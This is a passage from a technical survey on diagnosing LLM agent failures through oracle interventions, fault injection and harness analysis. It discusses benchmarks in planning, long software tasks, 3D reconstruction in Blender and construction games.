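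This narrows down the failure but doesn't explain it. The model may not have applied the rule about walls, or it may have tracked its position incorrectly. When Kumar and Cohen added short corrections for individual steps, taken from 60 training problems, both figures rose to 89%. But the corrections could include the best move from a position as well as the legal ones, so the improvement combines help with the rules and the plan.

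### Oracle intervention

An oracle intervention tests a suspected cause by experiment. The evaluator supplies a perfect version of one ingredient and measures how much success changes:

1. Choose an ingredient, such as the next step of a good plan or the current state of the task.
2. Produce a correct version of it, either with a program that has full access to the task or with the help of a human expert.
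3. Run the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with the ingredient and without it.
4. Subtract one success rate from the other:

$$\text{effect of an ingredient} = \text{success with it} - \text{success without it}$$

CaP-Bench's S1 tier, which supplies exact object positions, is an intervention of this kind on perception.

The effects of several ingredients need not add up. Here are two invented sets of tasks, with success in percent:

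| Supplied to the agent | Tasks that need both | Tasks where either is nearly enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Plan | 30 | 70 |
| State | 30 | 70 |
| Plan and state | 80 | 80 |

In the left column, the plan and the state each add 10 points alone but 60 together, because a good plan is of little use to an agent that doesn't know the current state. In the right column, each adds 50 points alone but they add only 60 together, because a correct next step already implies much of what the agent needs to know about the state. Therefore, no single percentage of failures can be attributed to planning.

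Averaging can hide whether the plan helps more with or without the state. The plan's average effect is 30 points in both columns, but in the left column it adds 10 points without the state and 50 with it, while in the right column it adds 50 without the state and 10 with it.

### LUMINA: planning, state and history in three games

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn et al., 2026) applies this method to three small games in which a program can compute the best action at every turn. ListWorld is the list-editing task described above, with the added rule that the agent must remove items from left to right. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a node with a given value and can request the children of only one node at a time. In GridWorld, the agent must cross a grid with holes and stay within a cost limit.

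The team used three interventions. The planning oracle describes a subtask for the current turn that leads to an optimal action. The state oracle summarises the current situation, such as the agent's location. History pruning deletes the record of earlier turns. The agent can do without that record only if it has the state summary, so there are six configurations: no help, plan, state, plan and state, state with pruning, and all three. The effect of pruning is therefore known only for agents that receive the state summary.

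The main tests used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out some reasoning before each action, but with their longer "thinking" mode turned off. The example transcripts in the prompt contained the same kind of oracle information as the test, because models did worse when the formats differed. A mismatch could have made useful oracle information look harmful.

Most interventions raised success, but the most useful one depended on the game. History pruning helped most in ListWorld, while the state summary helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to return to branches it has not yet explored. In GridWorld, the plan helped, the state summary made little difference and pruning lowered success. Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that help with planning consistently improves performance, but the size of the benefit varied. The benefit was minimal for Gemma 3 in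 ListWorld, in line with the Qwen3 results.

To compare model sizes, the team gave larger models longer tasks so that all the models started from similar success rates, about 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld and 75% in GridWorld. The plan then helped models of every size about equally. Pruning helped the 4B and 8B models but hurt the 14B and 32B models, and GPT-4o also did slightly worse with pruning in ListWorld. Larger models tended to gain more from the state summary.

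The larger models also had more turns to keep track of, which could also explain that last result. Task length explains the pruning result less easily, because a longer history should make pruning more useful, yet the larger models did worse without their history. They may have been using something in it that the summary left out, even though the summary was sufficient for choosing the best action.

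All the models failed more often as tasks became longer, including in settings where most of their actions were correct. In some of these settings, more than 60% of actions were optimal but the success rate was close to zero. Even a small error rate can cause many failures on long tasks. If each step is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. In ListWorld a single wrong removal is final, so a low success rate there doesn't imply that the agent usually chose the wrong action.

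The planning oracle works out the next subtask from the current state, so the subtask can also reveal part of that state, and the measured benefit of planning may include some benefit of state tracking. An agent can also ignore or misread a hint, which makes the benefit look smaller. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model following the added instructions. They also note that correct oracles are often impractical or hard to define for real applications. A program can find the shortest path across a small grid, but there is no comparable way to compute the best next step in a factory-building game or a large software project.

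### The oracle ladder: partial evidence can make things worse

Planning itself may involve more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 formal planning questions of eight types. They found that two abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. Operational reasoning covers single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Structural enumeration concerns the whole space of possibilities, such as which facts could ever become true. In their statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is a product:

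$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. This version fitted the data better than one that added the abilities. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration.

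To find out where models fail on structural questions, Huang and colleagues divided the work into three stages: encoding the problem, exploring the possibilities and extracting an answer. They then relieved the model of these stages one after another, a design they call an oracle ladder. On the first rung, the model does everything by reasoning. On the second, it can keep notes in files. On the third, it writes a program that encodes the problem, and a computer runs the exploration. On the fourth, an oracle supplies the results of a correct exploration, but not the answer.

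The clearest results come from 130 questions about which facts are reachable from the starting position. Qwen3.5 27B answered 55.4% correctly without evidence. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the model was given a partial list, containing only the facts reachable within a limited number of steps. With the complete list, accuracy rose to 70.0%, and adding details about plan length did not improve it further. The partial list covered about half of the reachable facts, so the model probably treated facts missing from the list as unreachable.

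Two controls suggest that the content of the evidence mattered. Irrelevant text of the same length had no measurable effect, while a false list that supported the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 22.8 points (95% interval 12.2 to 33.3). Gemma 4 12B followed the same pattern, losing 15.3 points with partial evidence and gaining 14.7 with the complete list.

In any oracle intervention, an incomplete oracle can produce a negative effect as well as understate a benefit. An evaluator who had tried only the partial list would have measured an effect of −18.5 points and might have concluded that the model didn't need help with exploration.

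The results were less clear for the other two structural tasks. One asks for a landmark, a fact that must become true in every successful plan, and the other is about which actions can ever become possible. The table shows Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy in percent. The reasoning column comes from a different run, which explains the small difference from 55.4%.

| Task | Reasoning alone | Model's own program | Complete evidence |
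|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable facts | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 |
| Landmarks | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 |
| Reachable actions | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read an enumeration but can't produce one. The evidence that it can't produce one is good. Its programs mostly failed because they encoded or explored the problem incorrectly, and whenever a program's enumeration was right, so was the final answer. The claim that it can read one holds mainly for reachable facts. Complete evidence did not help with landmarks, and the model still got 90% of the questions about reachable actions wrong. When supplying an ingredient has almost no effect, the model may already have had it, may have been unable to use it, or may still have failed for another reason.

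### Human plans for long software tasks

In software projects, people usually have to write the oracle's plan. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes human-written plans for 20 command-line tasks, selected from 958 computer science assignments and 50 real workflows. The projects average more than 15,000 lines of code, and an expert would need over 1,000 minutes for a typical task. One set of tests checks the new requirements, and another checks that existing functions still work. An agent solves a task only if it passes every test in both sets. A step score records the share of the requirements tests or subtasks that it passed.

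None of the nine combinations of agent and model solved more than 16.7% of the tasks in a single attempt. Depending on the combination, 38% to 65% of runs ended with a step score below 30%. Feng and colleagues say that most tasks stalled at this early stage, but this is true of only the three open models and one of the six commercial ones.

A low step score shows how little the agent completed, but not why. When later steps depend on earlier ones, a badly executed command near the start has the same effect on the score as a bad plan. A score taken only at the end also can't distinguish an agent that never made progress from one that undid its own work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) recommends repeated checkpoints because they show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost.

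Feng and colleagues also read 50 failed transcripts. Often the agent made a superficial fix, reran the command, got the same error and repeated this until it reached the limit. They interpret this as the agent failing to recognise that its plan was no longer valid. But an agent that had a sound plan and misread the error would produce much the same transcript, and in other runs agents did mistake faults in the environment for faults in the code.

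The interventions are more informative. In one, people gave the agent the main steps of a plan but no code. In another, the agent could ask a person for guidance up to three times. In the self-correction condition, the agent worked in three rounds and received test results between them.

| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex: solved (%) | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: solved (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
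| Single attempt | 15.0 | 8.8 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| Self-correction | 40.0 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7 | 10.7 | 58.3 | 15.4 |
| Human guidance | 45.0 | 25.9 | 58.3 | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 35.4 |

The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that the gains from self-correction are marginal and those from human help significantly higher. Self-correction added 25 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 38 for Opus 4.6. Extra attempts alone can't explain these gains, because three independent attempts without feedback solved only 20% and 25% of the tasks at least once. The human plan did better than self-correction by only 1.7 and 3.3 points. If these figures come from three runs of each task, as the main results do, that is a difference of one run out of 60 for GPT-5.3-Codex and two for Opus 4.6.

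Having a plan mainly made agents faster. They reached about the same success rate as agents without one in roughly 40% of the time or less, though that figure excludes the time people spent writing the plan.

These results also show that the effects of different kinds of help are not always additive. For Opus 4.6, the plan and the guidance each added about 42 points alone, but together they added only 45. When the model already had guidance, the plan added 3.4 points, probably because both supplied much of the same information. A person who writes a plan also interprets the requirements and knows which parts of the project matter, so the plan's 42-point gain reflects that knowledge as well as the planning itself.

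Even with both kinds of help, Opus 4.6 failed 38% of the tasks. Execution was an even larger problem in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), where agents given human-written plans succeeded only 36.4% of the time, and 34% of their actions left the web page unchanged. An agent may also depart from a good plan, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats choosing a plan and following it as separate abilities. The final success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them, so an evaluation that supplies a plan should also record how much of it the agent followed.

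Recent results for newer models look different from those in LongCLI-Bench. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists results from September 2026 for 30 app development tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 28.0% of them (interval 13.3% to 42.0%), but its average completion rate was 82.2%. The tasks and scoring differ from LongCLI-Bench's, so this doesn't measure progress since then, but it suggests that a strong agent can now fail most tasks in a benchmark while nearly finishing many of them.

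### Fault injection: damaging one component at a time

In fault injection, the evaluator does the opposite, damaging one component and measuring how far the success rate falls. The two methods measure different things, because a component can be essential without causing any of the current failures. For example, cutting a robot's power would stop every run, even if the power supply had never caused a failure.

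In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) used fault injection on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red block and put it in a target zone. Either Llama 3 or a fixed script with access to the exact positions planned the movements. Each planner had 75 episodes, paired by random seed and fault. The faults were out-of-date sensor readings, a slipping grip, movement targets beyond the arm's reach, a combination of sensor delay and slipping, and corrupted text in the language model's plan.

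The script succeeded in 64% of episodes and Llama 3 in 44%. The entire difference came from the 15 pairs with corrupted plans, in which the script always succeeded and Llama 3 never did. But the script doesn't produce a text plan, so the corruption didn't affect it. Joy therefore treats this result as a test of the text interface, not of reasoning.

In the other 60 pairs, both planners succeeded 33 times, and always in the same episodes. Joy concludes that the language model shows no reasoning deficit under physical faults. A breakdown of the 60 pairs shows why this doesn't follow:

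| Condition | Pairs | Successes for each planner | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | The task was easy for both |
| Sensor delay | 15 | 15 | The error was too small to spoil the grasp |
| Target out of reach | 15 | 0 | The fault made success impossible |
| Slipping grip, with or without delay | 20 | 8 | The random seed determined whether the block slipped |

In 25 pairs both planners always succeeded, and in 15 both always failed. In the remaining 20, the shared seed made the block slip for both planners or for neither. Each planner wrote one plan at the start and could not pick the block up again, so better planning couldn't have changed the outcome. Almost none of the 60 pairs could have revealed a difference in planning under faults.

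The sample is also smaller than it looks. Each fault was tested in only five episodes at each strength. The model always chose its most likely output, and the blocks were in fixed positions. In the out-of-reach condition, all five repeats gave exactly the same placement error, so they amount to one observation. The three strengths of sensor delay were in practice the same fault, because the simulator had only half a second of history. Even if the 25 easy pairs had been independent, a planner that failed 5% of such tasks would have had a 28% chance of passing all of them.

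Finer measurements showed differences between the two planners. With the medium out-of-reach fault, the block ended up 32 cm from the target under Llama 3 and 22 cm under the script. Llama 3 also caused safety violations at all three strengths of this fault, while the script caused them only at the highest. These differences don't establish a planning deficit either, but they show that the planners didn't behave identically.

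A better test would use faults that a good planner can overcome. The agent would see that the block had slipped and could write a new plan. The block's position would vary between episodes. The evaluator would also decide in advance the largest difference that counts as equal, and run enough episodes to rule out a larger one.

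## Isolating spatial reasoning failures

An agent with a sound plan can still build the wrong shape. Suppose it writes code to copy a desk lamp from photographs, and the lamp's arm comes out too short. The agent may have underestimated the arm's length because the arm points towards the camera in one photograph. A second photograph may show the full length, but the agent failed to match the arm in the two pictures. If the agent could take its own photographs, it may never have taken one from the side. Or it may have estimated the length correctly but converted it into coordinates incorrectly.

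The task therefore requires four abilities: inferring shape from a single view, combining several views, choosing where to look, and turning measurements into coordinates. The finished lamp looks the same whichever ability failed. An evaluator can distinguish these failures by keeping the object the same and varying the information the agent can get about it.

### Four levels of access to the same object

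Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *3DHarnessBench*, took this approach with seven agents and 100 objects, including a bird, a staircase and a seashell. The agents wrote Python programs to rebuild each object in Blender, a widely used 3D modelling application. They worked at four levels of access:

| Level | What the agent can find out about the target | Ability that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
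| Single-view | One fixed image | Inferring shape from a view |
| Multi-view | Four fixed images, a quarter-turn apart | Combining views |
| Active Visual | Any view, through a camera that the agent controls | Choosing where to look |
| Full 3D Interaction | Any view, plus dimensions, positions and other measurements | Measuring, and turning measurements into coordinates |

At every level, the agent can run its program and look at images of its own reconstruction. In Active Visual, the target is in a separate copy of Blender, where a filter rejects every command except camera movements, display settings and screenshots. The agent starts with no images of the target and has to take its own.

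The two upper levels, unlike an oracle intervention, only give the agent the means to collect better evidence. An agent that uses them badly can get less information than it would from four fixed images.

### Two ways to compare shapes

Chamfer distance measures how far apart two surfaces are. The grader picks 8,192 points on the surface of each object, moves both sets to the same centre and scales each to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. For every point p on the target, P, it finds the nearest point q on the reconstruction, Q, and squares the distance between them. It averages these squares, repeats the process in the other direction and adds the two averages:

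$$\text{CD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\min_{q \in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\min_{p \in P}\lVert p-q\rVert^2$$

The first average rises when the reconstruction lacks a part, and the second rises when it has an extra part. Zero means a perfect match. The grader tries 24 orientations and keeps the best result, so it doesn't penalize an object for lying on its side. Because of the scaling, it doesn't penalize an object for being twice the correct size either. Chamfer distance therefore measures proportions, not absolute size or position.

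It is also fairly insensitive to small missing parts. Suppose a reconstruction lacks a handle that holds 2% of the target's points, each 0.3 from the nearest remaining surface. The missing handle adds 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 to the distance. A surface that is off by 0.03 everywhere adds 0.03² in each direction, for the same total, although most people would consider the missing handle a worse mistake.

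Embedding similarity compares the overall character of two objects. A neural network converts each object into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar objects similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Liu and colleagues used Uni3D to compare the shapes themselves and three other networks to compare images of them. They also measured topology error, which reflects mistakes in the number of separate pieces, holes and enclosed cavities.

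*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the 100 objects, checked such measures against about 3,100 human votes on pairs of reconstructions. Across 12 models, the average image similarity from one of these networks, SigLIP-2, had a correlation of 0.96 with human preference. This supports using the measure to rank models. It doesn't show that the measure is accurate enough to identify the better of two versions of the same object, which an agent needs to do when it revises its work.

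### One view and four views

The table shows the average Uni3D similarity at each level. The last column is the relative change when agents chose their own views instead of receiving four fixed ones.

| Agent | One view | Four views | Own views | Full access | Change from four views to own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.927 | +16.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.848 | +14.9% |
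| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.879 | +10.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.832 | 0.884 | +8.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 | +5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.783 | −8.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.495 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.679 | −16.5% |

Three extra images helped every agent, but six of the seven gained only 3% to 5%. Gao and colleagues found an even smaller effect in an earlier test of six Gemini and Gemma models, where going from one image to four changed image similarity by no more than 0.012 for any model.

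The gain may be so small because the extra images contain little new information. Many objects are symmetrical, and the models can already predict what a bird looks like from behind. The prompt includes an instruction to infer hidden sides from symmetry and object type, so the single-view level tests general knowledge as well as perception. Alternatively, the images may contain useful information that the models fail to combine.

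A smaller experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four images of ten objects, along with the camera's position and direction for each image. Uni3D similarity rose from 0.704 to 0.839, and Chamfer distance fell from 0.0199 to 0.0077. Since the images were the same, the model had previously been unable to use some of the information in them. On the full set of objects, adding three images had raised the same model's similarity by only 0.030.

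The camera data also make it possible to calculate sizes, so part of the gain may come from better measurement rather than from matching the views. Another condition added a grid with known spacing to the images. Similarity rose about as much as with the camera data, to 0.835, but Chamfer distance fell only to 0.0172. The grid condition also replaced the standard images with screenshots from Blender's window, which makes the grid's effect harder to interpret. The grid and camera data together gave slightly worse results than the camera data alone.

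All the study's ablations use the same ten objects. Nine are plants, animals, corals or shells, and the only manufactured object is a staircase. The paper reports no reruns, so small differences between conditions could be noise.

### Choosing where to look

The agents' similarity scores differed most at the level where they controlled the camera. The weakest agent's score there was 45% below the strongest agent's, compared with 25% when all of them received the same four images. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 did worse when they controlled the camera than when they were given the four images.

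Liu and colleagues tested two explanations for these losses. To test the quality of the screenshots, they let the agents choose their views as before but standardised the display before each screenshot, hiding overlays and selection marks and switching to fully rendered surfaces. To test the choice of views, they gave the agents the screenshots that Fable 5 had taken of the same objects, about 13 per object. The table shows Uni3D similarity on the ten objects:

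| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed images | 0.761 | 0.620 |
| Own views | 0.678 | 0.372 |
| Own views, standardised screenshots | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Views chosen by Fable 5 | 0.761 | 0.490 |

The two agents seem to have had different problems. Gemini recovered nearly all of its loss with borrowed views, which suggests that it had collected too little evidence. MiniMax recovered nearly all of its loss with standardised screenshots but only about half with Fable 5's views. Its own screenshots were often distant, badly framed or taken with unsuitable display settings. MiniMax lost 0.248 on these ten objects but only 0.095 on the full set, so its overall difficulty was smaller than this sample suggests.

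Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the gap between agents comes from how they handle the observation interface, not from 3D reasoning. The ablations support this as an explanation of why Gemini and MiniMax did worse than they had with four fixed pictures, but they don't explain why the two agents failed to improve. With better images, both only returned to roughly their four-picture similarity, while the five other agents rose well above theirs. Gemini did no better with 13 well-chosen views than with the four fixed pictures, so it may also have trouble combining views.

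The number of screenshots is a poor guide to success:

| Agent | Screenshots of the target | Screenshots of its own reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.7 | 43.1 |
| Opus 5 | 17.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Fable 5 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 2.6 |

MiniMax took the most screenshots and had the worst result. Many of its screenshots nearly repeated the same view at a different zoom or angle. Liu and colleagues attribute Gemini's loss partly to its small number of screenshots, but Qwen took hardly more pictures of the target and still improved, so what the pictures show must matter too. Opus 5, for example, sometimes moved the camera's clipping plane, the distance at which Blender starts to draw objects, so that it cut through the target and exposed the geometry inside.

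The agents only partly chose their own views, because they had instructions to inspect the front, rear, left, right, top, bottom and two three-quarter views, with close-ups of anything unclear. Gemini averaged five screenshots, fewer than the eight listed views. Its short inspections may reflect a failure to follow instructions, or a habit of finishing early, as much as poor judgement about where to look.

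### From measurements to coordinates

Full access gave every agent its highest Uni3D similarity and lowest Chamfer distance. For Opus 5, Chamfer distance fell from 0.011 with four fixed images to 0.004 with its own views and 0.002 when it could also take measurements. Other measures improved less consistently. Gemini's reconstructions looked slightly more like the target with four fixed images than with full access, and Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max had lower topology errors with their own views alone than with measurements as well.

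An agent with full access has to decide what to measure and then use the result. To study the second step alone, Liu and colleagues gave Opus 5 four fixed images of the ten objects, along with measurements it did not have to request. The overall measurements were the object's dimensions, centre and bounding box (the smallest box that encloses it). The part measurements were the size and position of each unnamed part and how often parts repeated.

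| Added to the four images | Chamfer distance | Uni3D similarity | Topology error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0150 | 0.813 | 0.905 |
| Overall measurements | 0.0103 | 0.809 | 0.709 |
| Part measurements | 0.0099 | 0.856 | 0.419 |
| Both | 0.0084 | 0.830 | 0.578 |

With both sets of measurements, Chamfer distance fell by 44%, so Opus 5 could use the numbers to place surfaces more accurately. The overall dimensions improved the proportions but barely changed Uni3D similarity. The part measurements cut the topology error by more than half, probably because they also show how many parts the object has. That count is as much planning information as measurement, because it helps determine how to divide up the object.

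High scores with full access are weak evidence of visual skill. Opus 5's program for the seashell contains a spiral that the agent fitted to points sampled from the target's surface. The instructions prohibited copying the target but allowed such measurements. Fitting a curve to sampled points takes mathematical and programming ability, and an agent could do it with little help from the images. Full access also differs from the previous level in a second way, because it puts the target and the reconstruction in the same scene, where the agent can compare them side by side.

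MiniMax could not recover the bird's jointed structure even with full access. The measurements it needed were available, so for this object it must have failed either to request the right ones or to use them correctly.

### First drafts and later revisions

Liu and colleagues also compared each agent's first working program with its last under full access. Opus 5 had the best first drafts, followed by Fable 5, and both improved relatively little afterwards. MiniMax had the weakest first drafts on most measures but gained the most from revision. Qwen reduced its Chamfer distance more than any other agent. The team concludes that producing a good first reconstruction and correcting it are distinct abilities.

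The rankings differ, but some difference is expected because an agent that starts far from the target has more obvious mistakes to fix. As with recovery rates, a fairer comparison would give all the agents the same faulty work to correct.

Comparing the first draft with later revisions also partly reflects working style, because the agent may inspect and measure the target without limit before it writes anything. An agent that studies the target carefully and then writes one good program appears strong at drafting and weak at revision. If the same agent wrote a rough program early and improved it while inspecting the target, it would show the opposite pattern, even if the final result were identical.

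### What else changed between the levels

Each model ran in its developer's command-line harness, such as Claude Code for Opus 5 and Codex CLI for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the differences between agents may come from the harnesses. Comparing one agent across the four levels only partly avoids this problem, because at the two interactive levels images of the target arrive as the results of tool calls. A harness that handles these images badly would lower the scores at those levels, and the loss would look like weak spatial reasoning by the model.

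A second confound affects every agent's gain from controlling the camera. With fixed images, the agent wrote a first program and had three rounds of refinement. At the interactive levels, the agent had no limit on turns or tool calls and worked until it reported that it was finished. The instructions also changed, telling the agent to find the largest discrepancy, correct it and repeat until no major one remained.

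Opus 5 produced an average of 4.2 versions of each object with four fixed images and 17.2 when it controlled the camera. Its output grew from about 130,000 to 328,000 tokens per object, and the cost rose from $2.55 to $10.74. Some of its 16.4% gain may come from the additional revisions rather than from better views. More revision doesn't guarantee a gain, since Gemini and MiniMax also wrote over twice as many versions and did worse. But the study didn't test Opus 5 with four fixed images and unlimited time, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from choosing views.

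### Programs that fail before the shape matters

In *3DCodeBench*, models wrote Blender programs for 212 kinds of object from a written description or four images. Gao and colleagues also tested retries on 11 of the 12 models, and 31% of those models' first programs produced no valid object. About 90% of the failures came from mismatches with Blender 5.0, such as the use of options removed since older versions. As with the empty scenes in VoxelCodeBench, an average that counts these failures as zero reflects knowledge of Blender as well as spatial ability.

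Gao and colleagues therefore report results both with and without the failed programs, and the two can give different impressions of a model. Claude Opus 4.7's programs worked 91% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash's only 46%. But human voters, who saw only objects from working programs, rated Gemini's higher (1,119 against 1,006 on the Elo scale, which derives ratings from pairwise comparisons). Leaving out failures may favor the less reliable model, because the objects that remain may be easier ones.

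Retries raised the share of working programs from 69% to 97%. Gao and colleagues describe this as the effect of error feedback, but the retries included a fresh attempt without feedback, as well as up to two attempts with the error message. For the nine models with a full breakdown, the fresh attempt fixed 549 of 1,043 initial failures and the attempts with feedback fixed another 393, so over half of the recoveries needed no information about the error.

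The benefit of the error messages depends on the model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a fresh attempt fixed 32% of the failures, and feedback then fixed 75% of those that remained. Feedback clearly helped this model, because two more fresh attempts would have fixed only about 54% of the remaining failures even if each had matched the first attempt's 32% rate. For GPT-5.4 mini, a fresh attempt fixed 78% of the failures, and feedback fixed 92% of the rest. Two more fresh attempts at the 78% rate would have fixed 95% of the rest, so this model's results don't show a benefit from reading the error.

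Fixing these errors did not improve the shapes. In another experiment, models were given written descriptions and worked in their makers' own harnesses, where they could run and edit their programs for 10 to 15 minutes. The share of working programs rose from 72% to 99.5% on average. For objects that a model completed both with and without the harness, Uni3D similarity changed by only −0.003. Gao and colleagues conclude that harnesses fix interface errors but don't produce more accurate geometry.

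That conclusion is too broad for the experiment. The supplied script for running Blender printed text output and errors, and the instructions told the agent to continue until the program ran and produced an object. The agent could not tell from that feedback whether a leg was too short. In *3DHarnessBench*, where agents could compare their work with the target, most produced much better shapes.

The main spatial fault that Gao and colleagues describe is disconnected or floating parts. They identified it by looking at the rendered results and do not report how often it occurred. A chair leg may float because the model used a wrong coordinate, represented the chair's structure incorrectly, or moved the seat after placing the leg correctly. A program could count disconnected pieces, but it would have to allow for objects that really consist of separate pieces. Finding the cause would take a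 further test, such as giving the model the correct attachment points.

Gao and colleagues tested whether models could find such faults themselves. Five models looked at images of their finished objects and could rewrite the program up to twice. When they worked from written descriptions, all five improved slightly on image-text similarity. When they worked from images, four of the five scored slightly worse. Raw images also lowered success in CaP-Bench, but here the measure may be at fault. The team inspected some of the apparent losses and found that several revised objects looked better than the originals. SigLIP-2 similarity gives more weight to general appearance than to exact geometry, so a correct repair can lower the score.

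### Building from text descriptions

In some construction environments, agents receive only text and must work out the layout of the scene from it. This removes visual perception as a possible cause of failure but makes it more important to keep track of where objects are.

*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tests agents in Factorio, a game in which players mine resources and build automated factories. Agents write Python programs that place and connect machines, and they see only the programs' printed output and error messages. In the structured part of the benchmark, they have 128 steps to reach a production target for each of 24 products. The simplest product needs at most two machines, and the most complex needs almost 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of six models, succeeding in 21.9% of its runs.

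Agents often placed machines too close together or on top of each other, left no room for connections, or put inserters (the arms that move items between machines) in the wrong place. Hopkins and colleagues attribute these mistakes to weak spatial reasoning. Their evidence is mainly their reading of the runs and the drop in success as products became more complex. More complex products also require longer plans and more code, so the drop alone doesn't show that spatial reasoning was the cause.

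The misplaced machines may have other causes too. An agent sees the position of an existing machine only if its program prints it, and print statements made up 43% of Claude's code but 10% of GPT-4o's. Programs can also store positions in variables, which go out of date when the factory changes. After 32 steps, the harness replaces older observations with a short summary that may leave out where things are. An agent that places one machine on top of another may therefore have reasoned badly about space, or it may have lacked the existing machine's current position.

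Hopkins and colleagues also describe agents that got stuck while debugging. GPT-4o once repeated the same incorrect function call for 78 steps and received an identical error each time. When a factory produced too little, agents often checked that each machine worked but not that the machines were connected properly. The second habit looks more like a spatial failure because it concerns how the parts fit together, but it could equally be a poor debugging strategy. Giving the agent a correct map of the connections would help to distinguish between these explanations.

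*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao et al., 2025) provides firmer evidence about individual actions. Agents build vehicles, bridges and rockets one component at a time in Besiege, a construction game with simulated physics. After each action, software returns either a description of the current structure or the reason it refused the action. Several copies of the same model share the work, with separate prompts for planning, drafting, reviewing and building. Each of eight models made 64 attempts at each of nine tasks.

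Because the software records a reason for every refusal, Xia and colleagues could count mistakes instead of inferring them from transcripts. Most refused actions involved a component that would overlap with another or an attachment to a surface that was already in use. Agents building bridges made more errors from excess connections, as they tried to reinforce the structure. Rockets have fewer components and so fewer free surfaces, and agents building them more often misjudged whether a surface was available.

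These counts show which rules the agents broke but don't explain why whole projects failed. An agent can recover from a refused action by choosing another position, and a bridge can collapse even if the software accepted every component. Spatial conflicts may also be common partly because nearly every action attaches something to something else, which leaves few opportunities for other mistakes.

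On the hardest tasks, only Seed-1.6 completed the longest bridge and only Grok-4 completed the rocket that agents had to assemble from two separately built sections, each in 3.1% of attempts. But the simulation ran after construction had finished, and the agents never saw the results. Xia and colleagues note that the benchmark has no outer loop in which agents could use those results to redesign. The success rates therefore measure how well agents design without testing, even though the agents received feedback on every component. The models in both construction studies are long out of date, so their success rates do not indicate what current agents can build.

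The overlaps in *BuildArena* have at least two possible causes. The agent may have lost track of which spaces were free, or it may have known which were free but miscalculated where the new component would end up. To separate these causes, an oracle could list every free surface before each action. If the agent stopped attaching components to occupied surfaces but still produced overlaps, the remaining fault would lie in working out the new component's size and orientation. A second oracle could then supply the exact space that each component would occupy in each possible position, so that the agent would only have to choose a position.

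## What each part of the harness changes

The harness could have caused some of the apparent spatial failures, for example by shortening the histories in Factorio. Memory handling is only one part of a harness, and each part can change the same model's score in a different way.

### The parts of a harness

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open coding harnesses on 12 dimensions, grouped into three layers. The control layer determines what happens next. The tool layer covers how the model reads, searches, edits and runs code. The resource layer manages the conversation history, stored information and the choice of models.

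In nine of the harnesses, the model chooses the next action. Agentless runs a fixed sequence of scripts that call the model at set points. Aider leaves the choice of files to the user and gives the model no tools to call, while Moatless Tools has 37 tools. But in every harness where the model chooses the next action, the tools let it read, search, edit and run code.

Rombaut did not measure performance. The table lists the main routes by which each part could affect a score:

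| Part | Can raise the score by | Can lower the score by |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Keeping a model at work that would otherwise stop early | Asking for steps that the task doesn't need |
| Tools | Turning several error-prone steps into one call | Lacking an operation that the model expects |
| Format of tool output | Showing the relevant line or error clearly | Burying it in a long log, or cutting it off |
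| Memory | Letting a run continue when its history becomes too long | Removing a detail that the model needs later |
| Limits on output and turns | Leaving room for long edits and revisions | Ending a run that was still making progress |
| Checks, retries and stopping rules | Catching an error early, or allowing another attempt | Prompting needless changes, or stopping too soon |

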